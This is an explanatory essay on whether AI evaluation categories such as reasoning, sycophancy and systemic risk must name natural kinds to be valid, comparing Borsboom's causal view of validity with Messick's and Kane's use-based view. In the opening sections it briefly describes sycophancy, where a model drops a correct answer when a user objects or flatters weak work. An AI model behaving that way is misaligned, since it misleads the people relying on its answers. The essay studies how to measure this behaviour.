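# Must Evaluation Categories Correspond to Natural Kinds to Be Valid?

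## Evaluation categories, validity and natural kinds

An evaluation category is a name under which people group and report the results of tests on an AI system. Researchers publish scores for "reasoning" and "coding", safety teams publish scores for "refusal" and "bias", and regulators sort models by the risk they pose. In each case, someone has to decide which test items belong together and that their results are evidence about the same thing. Measurement theorists and philosophers of science disagree about what makes such a decision valid. Some hold that the name must refer to something that exists independently of the grouping, while others hold that the grouping only has to serve its purpose.

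Reasoning, sycophancy and systemic risk are three such categories. Reasoning is a capability, something a system can do more or less well when a task calls for it. Sycophancy is a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want, for example by dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A model can do this on questions it gets right when nobody objects, so a test of ability alone would miss it. Systemic risk is a category created by regulation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves the term for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whose reach or foreseeable effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could cause large-scale harm.

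### From test items to a claim

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems from 2021, shows the steps in a simple case. A model reads each problem and writes a short answer. A program checks whether the answer matches the correct one exactly, and the share of matches is the score. Reasoning comes in only when someone assigns the score to a category, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The last step is a reader's claim that one model reasons better than another.

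Even for a benchmark as simple as GSM8K, it is hard to infer from a score which ability was measured. GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty of the problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so the creators gave their own model a calculator to remove that difficulty. A wrong answer might come from a failure in reading, reasoning or arithmetic, while a correct answer might be memorised. Models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same sort, and Bean and colleagues think it likely that the original problems had leaked into training data. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when scores are interpreted as measuring "logical reasoning".

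*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a common chain of inferences. A base model scores highly on a broad battery of tests, and people read the score as evidence of general reasoning. They then expect a product built on that model to do professional work, expect human reviewers to improve the result, and authorise its use on that basis. The benchmark recorded only the model's answers to the test questions. The later inferences all depend on "general reasoning", which the test and the job supposedly share.

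"Reasoning" is a risky label for benchmark scores. Freiesleben, in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), points out that people understand reasoning in a language model the way they understand it in each other. We associate reasoning in a person with broad knowledge and a strong memory, and we expect it to show up across many situations. Readers bring those expectations to scores labelled "reasoning", even though the test may provide no evidence for them.

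A sycophancy score also starts with test items. Testers write questions, add a user who pushes back, count how often the model abandons a right answer, and report the count as sycophancy. A reader may then conclude that the model also flatters bad poetry, which nobody tested. With systemic risk, lawmakers define the category first, and evaluators must then find test items that fit it, such as tasks that probe whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The resulting claim is partly legal, since it affects what the developer must do next.

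*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that starts from a "background concept", the loose set of meanings that a term has for different people. Software engineers may care about mathematical ability because their application needs correct sums, while cognitive scientists may want to compare models with human minds. Somebody has to choose one definition for one purpose (the "systematised concept") before it makes sense to build an instrument and ask whether it works.

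### How often benchmark builders define what they measure

Bean and colleagues checked how often people take that step. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model they had checked against human labels on 50 papers, then screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers went through those by hand and kept 445. For each one, they recorded how the paper defined the phenomenon it set out to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its authors claimed based on the results.

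Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the phenomenon. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested and the rest widely agreed, so about 59% of all the benchmarks rested on a contested definition or on none. That total is approximate because a later passage in the same paper applies the 47.8% to benchmarks in general. Branford and Kraft report it as more than half. Reasoning benchmarks made up 18.5% of the set. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people want it to, made up 8.1%, and Bean and colleagues single them out for often aiming at contested targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

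These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the sorting involved a fair amount of judgement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies build and release without going through a conference, which account for a good deal of safety testing.

A contested definition does not show that a category is empty. Goldsmiths tested for a real substance for many centuries without being able to say what gold was. The review shows that benchmark builders have mostly not settled what their categories mean, which leaves open whether those categories refer to anything real. The builders treated their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of the benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5%. A composite may be a sum of parts that someone chose to add up, with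 no suggestion that one thing underlies them. Treating "reasoning" as a single whole makes a stronger claim about the world.

### What a natural kind is

A natural kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains the term, is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people doing the grouping. Samples of zinc form a natural kind. Cars manufactured in Germany do not, because that grouping, though not arbitrary, depends on our interests. A single name can also cover more than one kind, as "jade" does for two different minerals. We can't tell from the word "reasoning" whether it names a natural kind like zinc, a grouping based on our interests like German cars, or several kinds like jade, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the question.

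On the strictest account, each natural kind has an essence, a property shared by all its members and by nothing else. Chemical elements are the standard example. An atom with 17 protons is chlorine and one with 18 is argon, and no atom falls between them because a nucleus can't contain a fraction of a proton. Even elements don't fit this account perfectly. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, notes that many properties of gold depend on the mass of the nucleus as well as on its 79 protons, and that only a few isotopes of gold last long enough to behave like gold at all. For sycophancy to be a kind in this sense, every sycophantic answer would have to share some feature that all other answers lack, and few people who use the word would want to commit themselves to that claim.

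Richard Boyd, another philosopher of science, offered a looser account modelled on biological species. Members of a species share a cluster of properties, none of which is strictly required for membership, and mechanisms keep these properties together. For example, people over 2.5 metres tall stay very rare because children inherit their build from their parents, and the disorders that produce extreme height often shorten life and make having children less likely. Boyd's term is "homeostatic property cluster", shortened here to "property-cluster kind".

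Boyd's account has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carl Craver doubts we can say where one mechanism stops and the next begins without relying on convention, which would make kinds depend partly on human choice. Matthew Slater would drop the requirement of a mechanism and ask only that the cluster be stable enough to reason from. Applying Boyd's account to sycophancy raises two questions that experiments can address: whether caving in to objections, echoing a user's politics and praising weak work go together across models, and if so, whether something in training keeps them together.

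Khalidi emphasizes what a kind lets us infer and explain. A chemist who knows that a sample is gold can infer that it melts at 1,337 kelvin, has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and conducts electricity well. "Dirt" is also well defined, roughly as matter that somebody doesn't want where it is, but a chemist who knows only that a sample is dirt can infer almost nothing else about it, since sand, oil and soot can all be dirt.

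Khalidi explains the contrast in terms of causes. Gold has a few core properties that cause many others, and our inferences about it succeed because they follow those causal links. Unlike Boyd, he does not think a kind always needs a mechanism that keeps its properties in balance. On his account, kinds can have fuzzy edges, and their usefulness depends on how generally the inferences hold and how many different inferences they support. Philosophers have long disagreed about how many a kind must support. John Stuart Mill required an inexhaustible supply, while Charles Sanders Peirce seemed content with one lasting, distinctive property beyond those in the definition.

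This account allows categories that people created to be kinds. Marriage is a matter of convention, yet Khalidi (2024) observes in *Natural Kinds* that unmarried men in many societies differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, none of which is part of the definition of marriage. So on Khalidi's account, systemic risk could be a kind even though legislators wrote its definition, but only if models that meet the definition also share other properties for causal reasons.

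In his later work, Nelson Goodman denied that kinds exist for us to discover. Goodman (1984) compares kinds to constellations. The stars of the Great Dipper were in the sky before anyone saw them, but so was every other possible pattern of stars, and this one became a constellation only when people picked it out. Likewise, a class becomes a kind only when someone distinguishes it from other classes on some principle. Goodman also held that we make the stars themselves, by drawing certain boundaries and not others. He preferred to speak of "relevant" rather than "natural" kinds, partly because the kinds in question are "habitual or traditional or devised for a new purpose" (quoted in P. D. Magnus, *On natural and relevant kinds*, 2020).

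In the same essay, in Partisan Review (1984), Goodman limits how we may classify, insisting that such making is "subject to severe constraints". He suggests that a description of the world might be wrong in the way that someone can put a jigsaw together wrongly. He still has to explain to his opponents why some ways of sorting work so much better than others, if not because they match something. Magnus takes that difference in success as the mark of a natural kind. He counts a kind as natural when inquiry succeeds with it and would have failed with a substantially different classification, and a classification that rests only on habit does not pass this test.

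### Attribute, kind and boundary

People arguing about whether a category is "real" often conflate three questions: whether an attribute exists, whether the things that have it form a natural kind, and whether the category has sharp boundaries. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Temperature is a good case to think with. It is as real as anything in physics, and thermometers that work on different principles agree about it. But there is no line in nature between warm things and hot things, and a lake and a loaf of bread that both happen to be at 20 degrees do not belong to a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with white things and with things that have a mass of one kilogram. In each case the members share a genuine property and very little else. (W. V. Quine was more generous and would have counted all positively charged objects as a kind. The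 Encyclopedia's authors wonder whether a uranium nucleus really belongs with a balloon that someone has rubbed on a jumper.)

On some accounts, natural kinds also need not have sharp boundaries. Some essentialists, including Brian Ellis, hold that one natural kind cannot shade gradually into another, because then we would be drawing the line between them ourselves. Those who accept property clusters reject this, because species shade into each other and they want to count species as natural kinds. Kincaid and Sullivan, in *Classifying Psychopathology*, describe a range of positions. The strongest puts every individual strictly in or out of the kind. The weakest requires only that some properties go together statistically, and allows that individuals may lie along a continuum that can only be divided arbitrarily.

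Psychologists can test the boundary question on its own with a statistical method called taxometric analysis, which *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* traces to Paul Meehl and co-workers. They use several observed measures to infer whether the unobserved attribute behind them comes in degrees or falls into separate groups. If the attribute comes in degrees, a clinician who needs a yes-or-no answer has to set a threshold by convention. Legal rules often do the same. The AI Act as passed, for example, presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though nobody supposes that models change their nature at that point.

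Reasoning in AI systems might turn out to be a matter of degree, like temperature, with no natural gap between models that reason and models that do not. A reasoning benchmark could then measure a real attribute very well, but the claim "this model can reason" would depend on a cut-off that somebody chose. Requiring a category to name something that exists is therefore weaker than requiring it to name a natural kind, and much weaker than requiring a kind with sharp boundaries. Sycophancy, for example, could exist even if it comes in degrees.

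### Two views of validity

Reasoning and sycophancy are both what psychologists call constructs, attributes that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity when it succeeds in measuring its construct, but the usual explanations of this idea hide a disagreement. Bean and colleagues explain it in one place as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure, and in another as the degree to which a score supports claims about that phenomenon. The first explanation emphasizes the phenomenon itself, while the second emphasizes the evidence for claims about it. Khalidi sees little distance between finding valid constructs and finding natural kinds, calling them "two sides of the same coin", though others would sharply distinguish them.

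On the discovery view, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues set out for psychological tests, a test or category is valid only if what it names exists independently of the test. If sycophancy were not a real tendency in models, a sycophancy test would be invalid even if people found its scores useful.

On the utility view, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the scores, whether or not the category names a real kind. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adopt this view, and Reynolds applies it to AI. A sycophancy score might therefore be valid for choosing between two versions of a chatbot but not for predicting how either would respond to a patient who asks about a diagnosis.

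## The discovery view: a test is valid only if what it measures exists

On the discovery view, a psychological test should work the way a bathroom scale does. People have a weight whether or not they step on a scale, and a heavier person pushes the needle further. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". So if intelligence does not exist, no IQ test can measure it, however carefully psychologists wrote the questions. And if intelligence exists but makes no difference to the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all.

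In 1957, the American psychologist Jane Loevinger had already tied validity to the measurement of traits that in some sense really exist. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom credits Loevinger and a few others with hinting at the causal definition, though he thinks the older writers relied too heavily on correlation. Loevinger also spoke of degrees of validity, whereas Borsboom treats it as all or nothing. A thermometer with erratic readings still measures temperature, because temperature still affects the readings, and Borsboom treats its accuracy as a separate question.

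### Truth and reference

Supporters of the utility view ask how strong the evidence for an interpretation of test scores is, while Borsboom and his co-workers ask whether the interpretation is true. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh propose that an IQ test is valid for measuring intelligence if and only if IQ scores measure intelligence. Gathering evidence for that claim is validation, which researchers do, while validity is a property that the test has or lacks. Hathcoat (2013) points out in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that a test could then be valid before anyone had evidence for it, and another could be invalid even though the evidence looked strong.

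Whether IQ scores "measure" intelligence depends on what measurement is, and psychologists have several theories of measurement. Borsboom and colleagues at first concluded that the meaning of validity is therefore partly a matter of choice, but Borsboom soon gave up that conclusion. In his dissertation, he argues that measurements of length, blood pressure and intelligence have almost nothing in common except the assumption that some attribute helps cause the readings.

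Borsboom also invents a test to argue that validity belongs to tests and not to interpretations. Its one question asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these answers measure no psychological attribute" has excellent support, yet nobody would call the test valid. The example has limited force because his opponents can accept both points and add that they never meant to defend interpretations of that sort. Borsboom answers that the only interpretations of interest have the form "this test measures that attribute", but people who care about the uses of tests deny that these are the only ones of interest.

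Borsboom's argument about reference is stronger. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings, but both refer to Venus. Borsboom thinks the word "intelligence" has to refer, in this sense, to something real before anyone can ask whether a test measures it. He can't see how "this test measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "attitudes do not exist" could both be true. Some theorists hope to avoid the problem by letting a construct's relations to other constructs fix its meaning. Borsboom objects that psychology's theories are too imprecise for those relations to single out one construct. If intelligence is whatever rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour, then many other things, perhaps including years of schooling, also fit the description.

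He also rejects usefulness as a criterion for validity. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, comes in a box heavy enough to be useful as a weapon, but that has no bearing on the test's validity. Researchers who study whether the test is valid want to know whether differences in intelligence produce differences in the scores.

### Why correlation is not enough

In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Almost everything in the social sciences correlates at least slightly with everything else, so on Guilford's account nearly every test is slightly valid for nearly everything. Borsboom considers this absurd, and he doesn't think requiring higher correlations would help. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, but a scale doesn't measure height. Even a perfect correlation would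 not be enough. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the size and distance of the same electrical discharge, but a microphone that records the thunder doesn't measure the brightness of the lightning.

Correlations also depend on who or what the researcher happens to test. Suppose someone uses an accurate ruler on a set of rods that are all the same length. The readings don't vary, so they can't correlate with length, and a strict correlational account would have to call the ruler invalid for these rods. On the causal account it stays valid, because the readings would differ if the lengths did. (A benchmark on which every leading model scores close to 100% is a different case. The models may still differ in ability, but the differences no longer reach the scores.)

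The same problem arises for AI. Models trained with more computation tend to do better on reasoning benchmarks, but looking up how much computation was used to train a model does not test its reasoning.

### The measurement model behind the view

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, have a standard model that fits this causal picture. Suppose researchers give several reasoning tests to a large number of language models. For each test *i*, the model is:

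x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>η + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a language model's score on test *i*, and η (eta) is its position on the latent variable, in this case reasoning. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> (lambda) is how much the expected score on test *i* rises when η rises by one unit. Everything else that affects the score, such as luck or knowledge that only this test requires, is included in ε<sub>i</sub> (epsilon). The equation is an ordinary regression except that nobody can observe η, so researchers can't check it with only one test and have to look at how scores on several tests vary together.

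Say there are three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and put η and all the scores on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Assume also that the ε terms have nothing to do with η or with each other. Any two tests then have only η in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

- tests 1 and 2: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- tests 1 and 3: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
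- tests 2 and 3: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Among language models with the same η, scores differ only because of the ε terms, so the correlations between tests drop to zero. For equally good reasoners, then, a model's score on test 1 doesn't help us predict its score on test 2. Psychometricians call this local independence.

In practice, researchers see the correlations and have to work back to the loadings. With three tests, they can calculate test 1's loading as the square root of 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, which is 0.9. But three correlations will usually yield some set of loadings, whether or not one latent variable is responsible. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If it correlates at 0.54 with test 1, its loading has to be 0.6, and it must then correlate at 0.48 with test 2 and 0.42 with test 3. Clearly different correlations in a large sample would be evidence against a single latent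 variable.

Passing such a check does not prove that η exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The results fit a well-known latent variable model perfectly, although no ability had produced them.

### Why the model needs something real

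A good fit doesn't prove that η exists, but Borsboom and colleagues argue that much of what psychometricians do with the model would make no sense if they treated η as just a convenient summary of the scores. If η were only a weighted sum of the answers, every set of questions would have its own η. Adaptive tests, which give different people different questions but place everyone on a single scale, would then have no single thing to measure.

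They also argue from the possibility of error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and we conclude that John is more intelligent. We might be wrong, and the statistical theory can estimate how likely that is. But we can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Samuel Messick, whose evidence-based definition of validity Borsboom rejects, agreed that anyone who admits such errors are possible has to be a realist.

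This argument isn't conclusive. A sceptic could say that being wrong about John just means that further testing would put Jane ahead. Borsboom and colleagues concede that they have shown only that realism is the natural reading of the model, and they leave their opponents to work out an alternative.

Another reason for realism is that the equation treats the scores as depending on η. That makes sense for a trait like dominance, because dominant people are more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders. It makes little sense for socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood, because a pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it. Status in this sense is a composite index, and calculating it doesn't require it to exist apart from its components. Borsboom calls this indexing and says the question of validity doesn't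 apply to it, though someone can still ask whether a survey measures income correctly.

On Borsboom's view, the concept of validity may not apply to many AI benchmarks, since most of the builders in Bean and colleagues' review treated the phenomenon they measured as a composite. If a composite is only a sum of chosen parts, his view implies that the total is neither a valid nor an invalid measurement. People can argue about whether it includes the right parts, but the answer depends on what they want to use the total for.

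### Differences between individuals and causes within them

The latent variable in the standard model describes how test-takers differ from each other. Borsboom and colleagues think differences in intelligence can cause differences in test scores across a population, but they don't think it follows that a person's intelligence causes that person's answers.

In the dissertation, Borsboom imagines Einstein taking an IQ test and having to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein looks at the numbers, tries a few rules, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes down 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but no further step that involves intelligence. By contrast, if Einstein increases his height by putting on platform shoes, he can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that changing one person's intelligence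 would likewise have the same effect as replacing that person with someone at the new level.

This difference may not show up in the statistics. Borsboom describes simulations in which Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave each simulated person a different latent structure, so that one person's scores over time depended on one latent variable, another's on two, and so on. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, a model with one or two latent variables had an excellent fit, even when it was wrong for most of the individuals.

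Naftali Weinberger, a philosopher of science, has objected that a variable can't be a cause in a population without being a cause in at least some of its members. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answers that a position on a latent variable is relative, like a place in a race. Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the 2014 Tour de France if he had cycled more slowly or if someone else had cycled faster. Similarly, John's position on a general intelligence factor could fall because everybody else improved, even if John didn't change. Borsboom admits that he doesn't find this purely comparative reading plausible, and that searches for "genes for intelligence" make little sense under it. His reply therefore answers a logical objection to the causal definition, but supports a much weaker claim than most psychologists want to make.

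Psychometricians have long had to imagine brainwashing a person between tests so that each attempt at a question starts afresh. Researchers who study language models can restore the same starting state as often as they like. They can also change something inside a model and test it again. A general factor in scores across many models would not show that the same factor affects how any one model performs, but researchers can use these experiments to investigate whether it does.

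### A real attribute need not be a natural kind

The causal definition requires a real attribute that affects the scores, but the things with this attribute need not form a natural kind. In one of Borsboom's examples, the wreck of the Titanic rusted because it was made of iron. This explanation works because the same chemical process occurs in any piece of iron under the sea. Two equally intelligent people may have much less in common. Borsboom imagines that one misses a question because he has trouble remembering a series of patterns, and the other because he has trouble rotating shapes in his mind. A test could be valid for intelligence even if people at the same level had no process in common.

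The definition doesn't require an attribute to have sharp boundaries either, and correlations often can't show whether it does. A model with five continuous personality traits predicts the same averages and correlations as one that sorts people into six types, so showing that the types exist requires other evidence.

Sometimes a test does pick out groups that share a process. Developmental psychologists show children a balance scale with weights at various distances from the middle and ask which side will go down. Children use different strategies at different stages of development, and researchers can design problems that a child with a given strategy will tend to get wrong. They can then check whether the children's answers fall into the groups the theory predicts. Hathcoat explains that validation should work this way on the causal definition, with researchers starting from a theory of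 how the attribute produces the answers and building the test around it. The children in a group resemble pieces of iron in that the same process explains what each of them does.

### From successful prediction to existence

To show that an attribute like intelligence exists, psychologists have often pointed to the success of their predictions. In 1904 Charles Spearman, who developed factor analysis, reported that children who judged pitch accurately also tended to judge brightness and weight accurately. He took this as evidence for a general intelligence. In 1992 Robert McCrae and Oliver John made a similar case for five broad personality traits. Scores on these traits are fairly stable over time and help predict what happens in people's lives, and McCrae and John found this hard to explain if the traits were fictions.

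Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. The scores predict other things, the existence of the attribute would explain why, and no rival explanation does as well, so the attribute probably exists. Someone who regards theories only as tools for prediction can refuse to explain why the scores predict well. Borsboom and colleagues repeat the usual objection that this leaves us not knowing why the tool works.

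The assumption about rival explanations is harder to defend. Some of the children in Spearman's study might have done well on all three tasks because they paid attention and understood the instructions. Similarly, two AI reasoning benchmarks might rank models in the same order because both sets of answers had leaked into the training data, or because larger models are better at almost everything.

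Even when the argument succeeds, it may not show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Thunder predicts lightning because an electrical discharge causes both, but this doesn't make loudness a measure of brightness. Likewise, the predictive success of IQ scores could show that something real causes them without showing that it is intelligence.

Supporters of the discovery view can't first establish that a test is valid and then infer that the attribute exists, because their definition of validity already requires the attribute to exist. They have to start from the test's predictions, which anyone can check without taking a side. Some philosophers reject the inference from validity to existence altogether, because they think validity claims serve a practical purpose and can't also support conclusions about what exists.

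### What would have to exist for a language model to reason

Suppose a company reports that its new model scores 90% on a reasoning benchmark and its old one 70%. On the causal definition, the benchmark is valid only if reasoning is a real attribute, models differ in it, and those differences affect their scores. If the new model had merely memorised more of the answers, its higher score would not be evidence of better reasoning.

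For reasoning to be a cause inside a single model, the model would need an internal process that it uses for many kinds of problem, perhaps one that keeps track of intermediate results and combines them. The process would not have to be confined to one part of the network or resemble anything in a human brain.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, could look for such a process. Suppose they found a mechanism that was active during logic puzzles, word problems and planning tasks. They could weaken it and see whether scores on all three fell while the model's grammar and recall of facts stayed the same. They could also strengthen it and see whether the model improved on new problems. Positive results would be direct evidence that something real affects the scores, which correlations between benchmarks can't provide. Researchers would still have to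 argue that the mechanism is responsible for reasoning and not, say, a more general ability to keep track of a long text.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben doubts that interpretability can support such realism yet, because its findings mostly concern narrow matters such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. A realist can reply that this is a problem for validation. If reasoning exists in language models and drives their scores, then some reasoning benchmarks are already valid and researchers just haven't shown it. This reply is consistent, but it only lets the realist say that a benchmark may be valid, which doesn't much help someone choosing a model today.

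The narrow findings may help the realist more than Freiesleben allows. If researchers can identify the mechanism a model uses to add numbers, they can check whether it produces the model's scores on an addition test. Tests of narrow skills might therefore meet the causal definition long before anyone settles whether tests of reasoning do. Researchers may also keep looking and find only separate mechanisms for different kinds of puzzle. A realist would then have to say that no benchmark measures reasoning in language models, even if companies kept using the scores to choose models and were happy with their choices.

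## The utility view: validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

If a company chooses models by their "reasoning" scores, supporters of the utility view would ask what it concludes from those scores, what it does as a result, and how good its evidence is for each step. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when the psychologist Edward Cureton wrote that the essential question about a test's validity is how well the test does the job people use it for.

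### From Messick to the *Standards*

Messick gave the view its best-known form in a 1989 handbook chapter. He restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), where he defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. He attributes validity to the meaning of the scores, not to the test, because scores depend on the questions, the people who take the test and the circumstances in which they take it.

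One of his examples is a spelling test that a teacher reads aloud. If a child gets every word wrong, the teacher can safely report that the child didn't spell the words correctly. But before reporting that the child can't spell, the teacher would have to rule out deafness, inattention and lack of interest. The same caution applies to a language model that scores zero on a chemistry test, since it may have refused to answer.

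Messick describes two ways a test can fail to support an interpretation. It can leave out part of the construct, or it can measure something irrelevant to it. Difficult wording in a history test, for instance, lowers the scores of pupils who know their history but read poorly. But the wording is not a flaw if an employer only wants to predict who will do well in a job that requires both history and reading, so what counts as an error in the scores depends on what someone wants to conclude from them.

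Messick also makes the consequences of testing part of validity. If a test harms a group because it is too narrow or picks up something irrelevant, the harm is a sign that the scores don't mean what people thought. If the test describes a real difference accurately and harm follows anyway, he treats the harm as a problem of social policy. In 1989 he set out these ideas in a grid, with interpretation and use along one axis and evidence and consequences along the other. Shepard (2016), who also ties validity to purpose, calls the grid a mistake because it led people to separate questions that belong together.

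Messick didn't think usefulness was enough. Even someone who only wanted to predict grades had to explain, in his view, what the scores meant and why they should predict anything. This made validation a very large task, and testers found his chapter hard to apply. (When someone asked Messick who he had written it for, he replied "Lee Cronbach", one of the two psychologists who had introduced construct validity in 1955.)

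Michael Kane made the task more manageable by asking testers to write out the reasoning that leads from people's answers to a conclusion or decision, then check whether each step is plausible. He described this approach in an early report, *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, and later in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his method, divides the reasoning into four steps. Testers turn what they observe into a score, take the score as typical of how the person performs under test conditions, infer how the person would perform in real life, and act on the result.

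The amount of theory that validation requires depends on the claim. Kane holds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Claims about constructs are among the hardest to validate, but they tend to be more useful.

The American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies take much the same position in the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. They say it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying the interpretation and use. In June 2024, the three bodies appointed a committee to revise this edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

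### Stating a use argument and testing it

The *Standards* include the example of a mathematics test that a school might use to decide which students are ready for an advanced course. The school's argument depends on six claims:

1. Students need certain skills before they start the course.
2. The test covers those skills.
3. Students would get similar scores on other questions of the same sort.
4. Other things, such as how well a student writes, have little effect on the scores.
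5. The school has a sound way to judge success in the course.
6. Students with high scores do better in the course than students with low scores.

The school can then look for evidence. Teachers can compare the questions with what the course demands, and the school can give students two versions of the test to see whether their scores agree. To find out whether high scorers do better in the course, the school would have to admit some low scorers for comparison. It might also discover that poor writers lose marks on problems they have solved correctly. It could then change the test or stop drawing conclusions about those students from their scores.

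Strong evidence for one claim doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if any span collapses. Evidence that supports one use of a test also doesn't automatically support another. A school may know that its test identifies students who are ready for the course and still have no grounds for using the scores to judge their teachers.

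Kane also evaluates an interpretation separately from its use, so rejecting the use doesn't show that the interpretation is wrong. The scores might accurately show who is ready for the course, and the school might still stop using them because the students it turned away gave up mathematics altogether.

None of the six claims refers to a single attribute called mathematical ability. The argument would be just as good if the skills were a mixed collection that the course happens to require.

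### The Apgar score

Doctors rely on an index of this mixed kind in the first minutes of a baby's life. In 1952 the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed a quick way to judge a newborn's condition. A doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, usually one minute and five minutes after birth, and adds up the points. Two babies can both score 6 for different reasons:

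| Sign | Baby A | Baby B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 2 (over 100 beats a minute) | 2 (over 100 beats a minute) |
| Breathing | 1 (weak or irregular) | 2 (strong and regular) |
| Muscle tone | 1 (limbs slightly bent) | 0 (limp) |
| Response to stimulation | 1 (grimace) | 1 (grimace) |
| Colour | 1 (pink body, blue hands and feet) | 1 (pink body, blue hands and feet) |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** |

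The general formula for such an index is:

η = Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the number of points for sign *i* and w<sub>i</sub> is its chosen weight. Apgar gave every sign a weight of 1. If she had counted breathing double, Baby A would score 7 and Baby B would score 8. The better choice of weights is the one that makes the total more useful to doctors, and neither choice would be a factual mistake about the babies.

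In the common-cause model behind the discovery view, η helps produce the scores, so dropping a test only makes the measure of η less precise. In an index, the scores produce η, so they needn't correlate at all, and a newborn's total without the score for colour is a different quantity. The five signs in that total do tend to worsen together when the baby is short of oxygen. But premature birth or drugs received through the mother's blood can also lower some of them, and the total doesn't show which of these happened.

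The score is still a powerful predictor. In 2001 Brian Casey and colleagues reported on about 132,000 babies born at term in a Dallas hospital. Of those who scored between 0 and 3 at five minutes, 244 per 1,000 died within four weeks, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 of those who scored 7 or more. A score that low was also linked to a much higher risk of death than highly acidic umbilical cord blood was, even though acidity is a physical quantity that a laboratory can measure directly.

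The score is much less informative about how a surviving child will develop, and American obstetricians and paediatricians advise against using it to predict this. A supporter of the utility view would say that the score is valid for spotting babies at high risk of death but not for predicting later development. Messick deliberately defines "score" broadly enough to include measures like this one, and even a school's dropout rate.

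### Usefulness first, existence later

The philosopher Kino Zhao took the view further in 2023, arguing that we should first establish that a test is useful and argue about what exists afterwards, if at all. Zhao distinguishes a "thick" sense of validity, in which a valid test accurately describes something in the world, from a "thin" sense, in which it works for a particular purpose in a particular context. Large parts of science will have to make do with unvalidated measurements if we insist on the thick sense. The thin sense lets us call many more tests valid, but we learn less from hearing that a test is valid.

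Zhao's main example is a company that surveys its customers to decide whether changing its service will make them more satisfied and loyal, and eventually raise profits. The company can usually find out whether the survey helped. It would have much more trouble showing that each customer has a definite amount of satisfaction and that the survey recorded it. Zhao sees no reason why lacking a theory of satisfaction should stop us from calling the survey valid.

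The thin sense also avoids a problem that the philosopher Hasok Chang describes. If we can only learn about an attribute by measuring it, we have nothing independent to check our instrument against. Comparing two instruments may not help, because when they disagree we often can't tell whether one is inaccurate or whether they measure different things. In the thin sense, the company can check its instrument against its profits instead.

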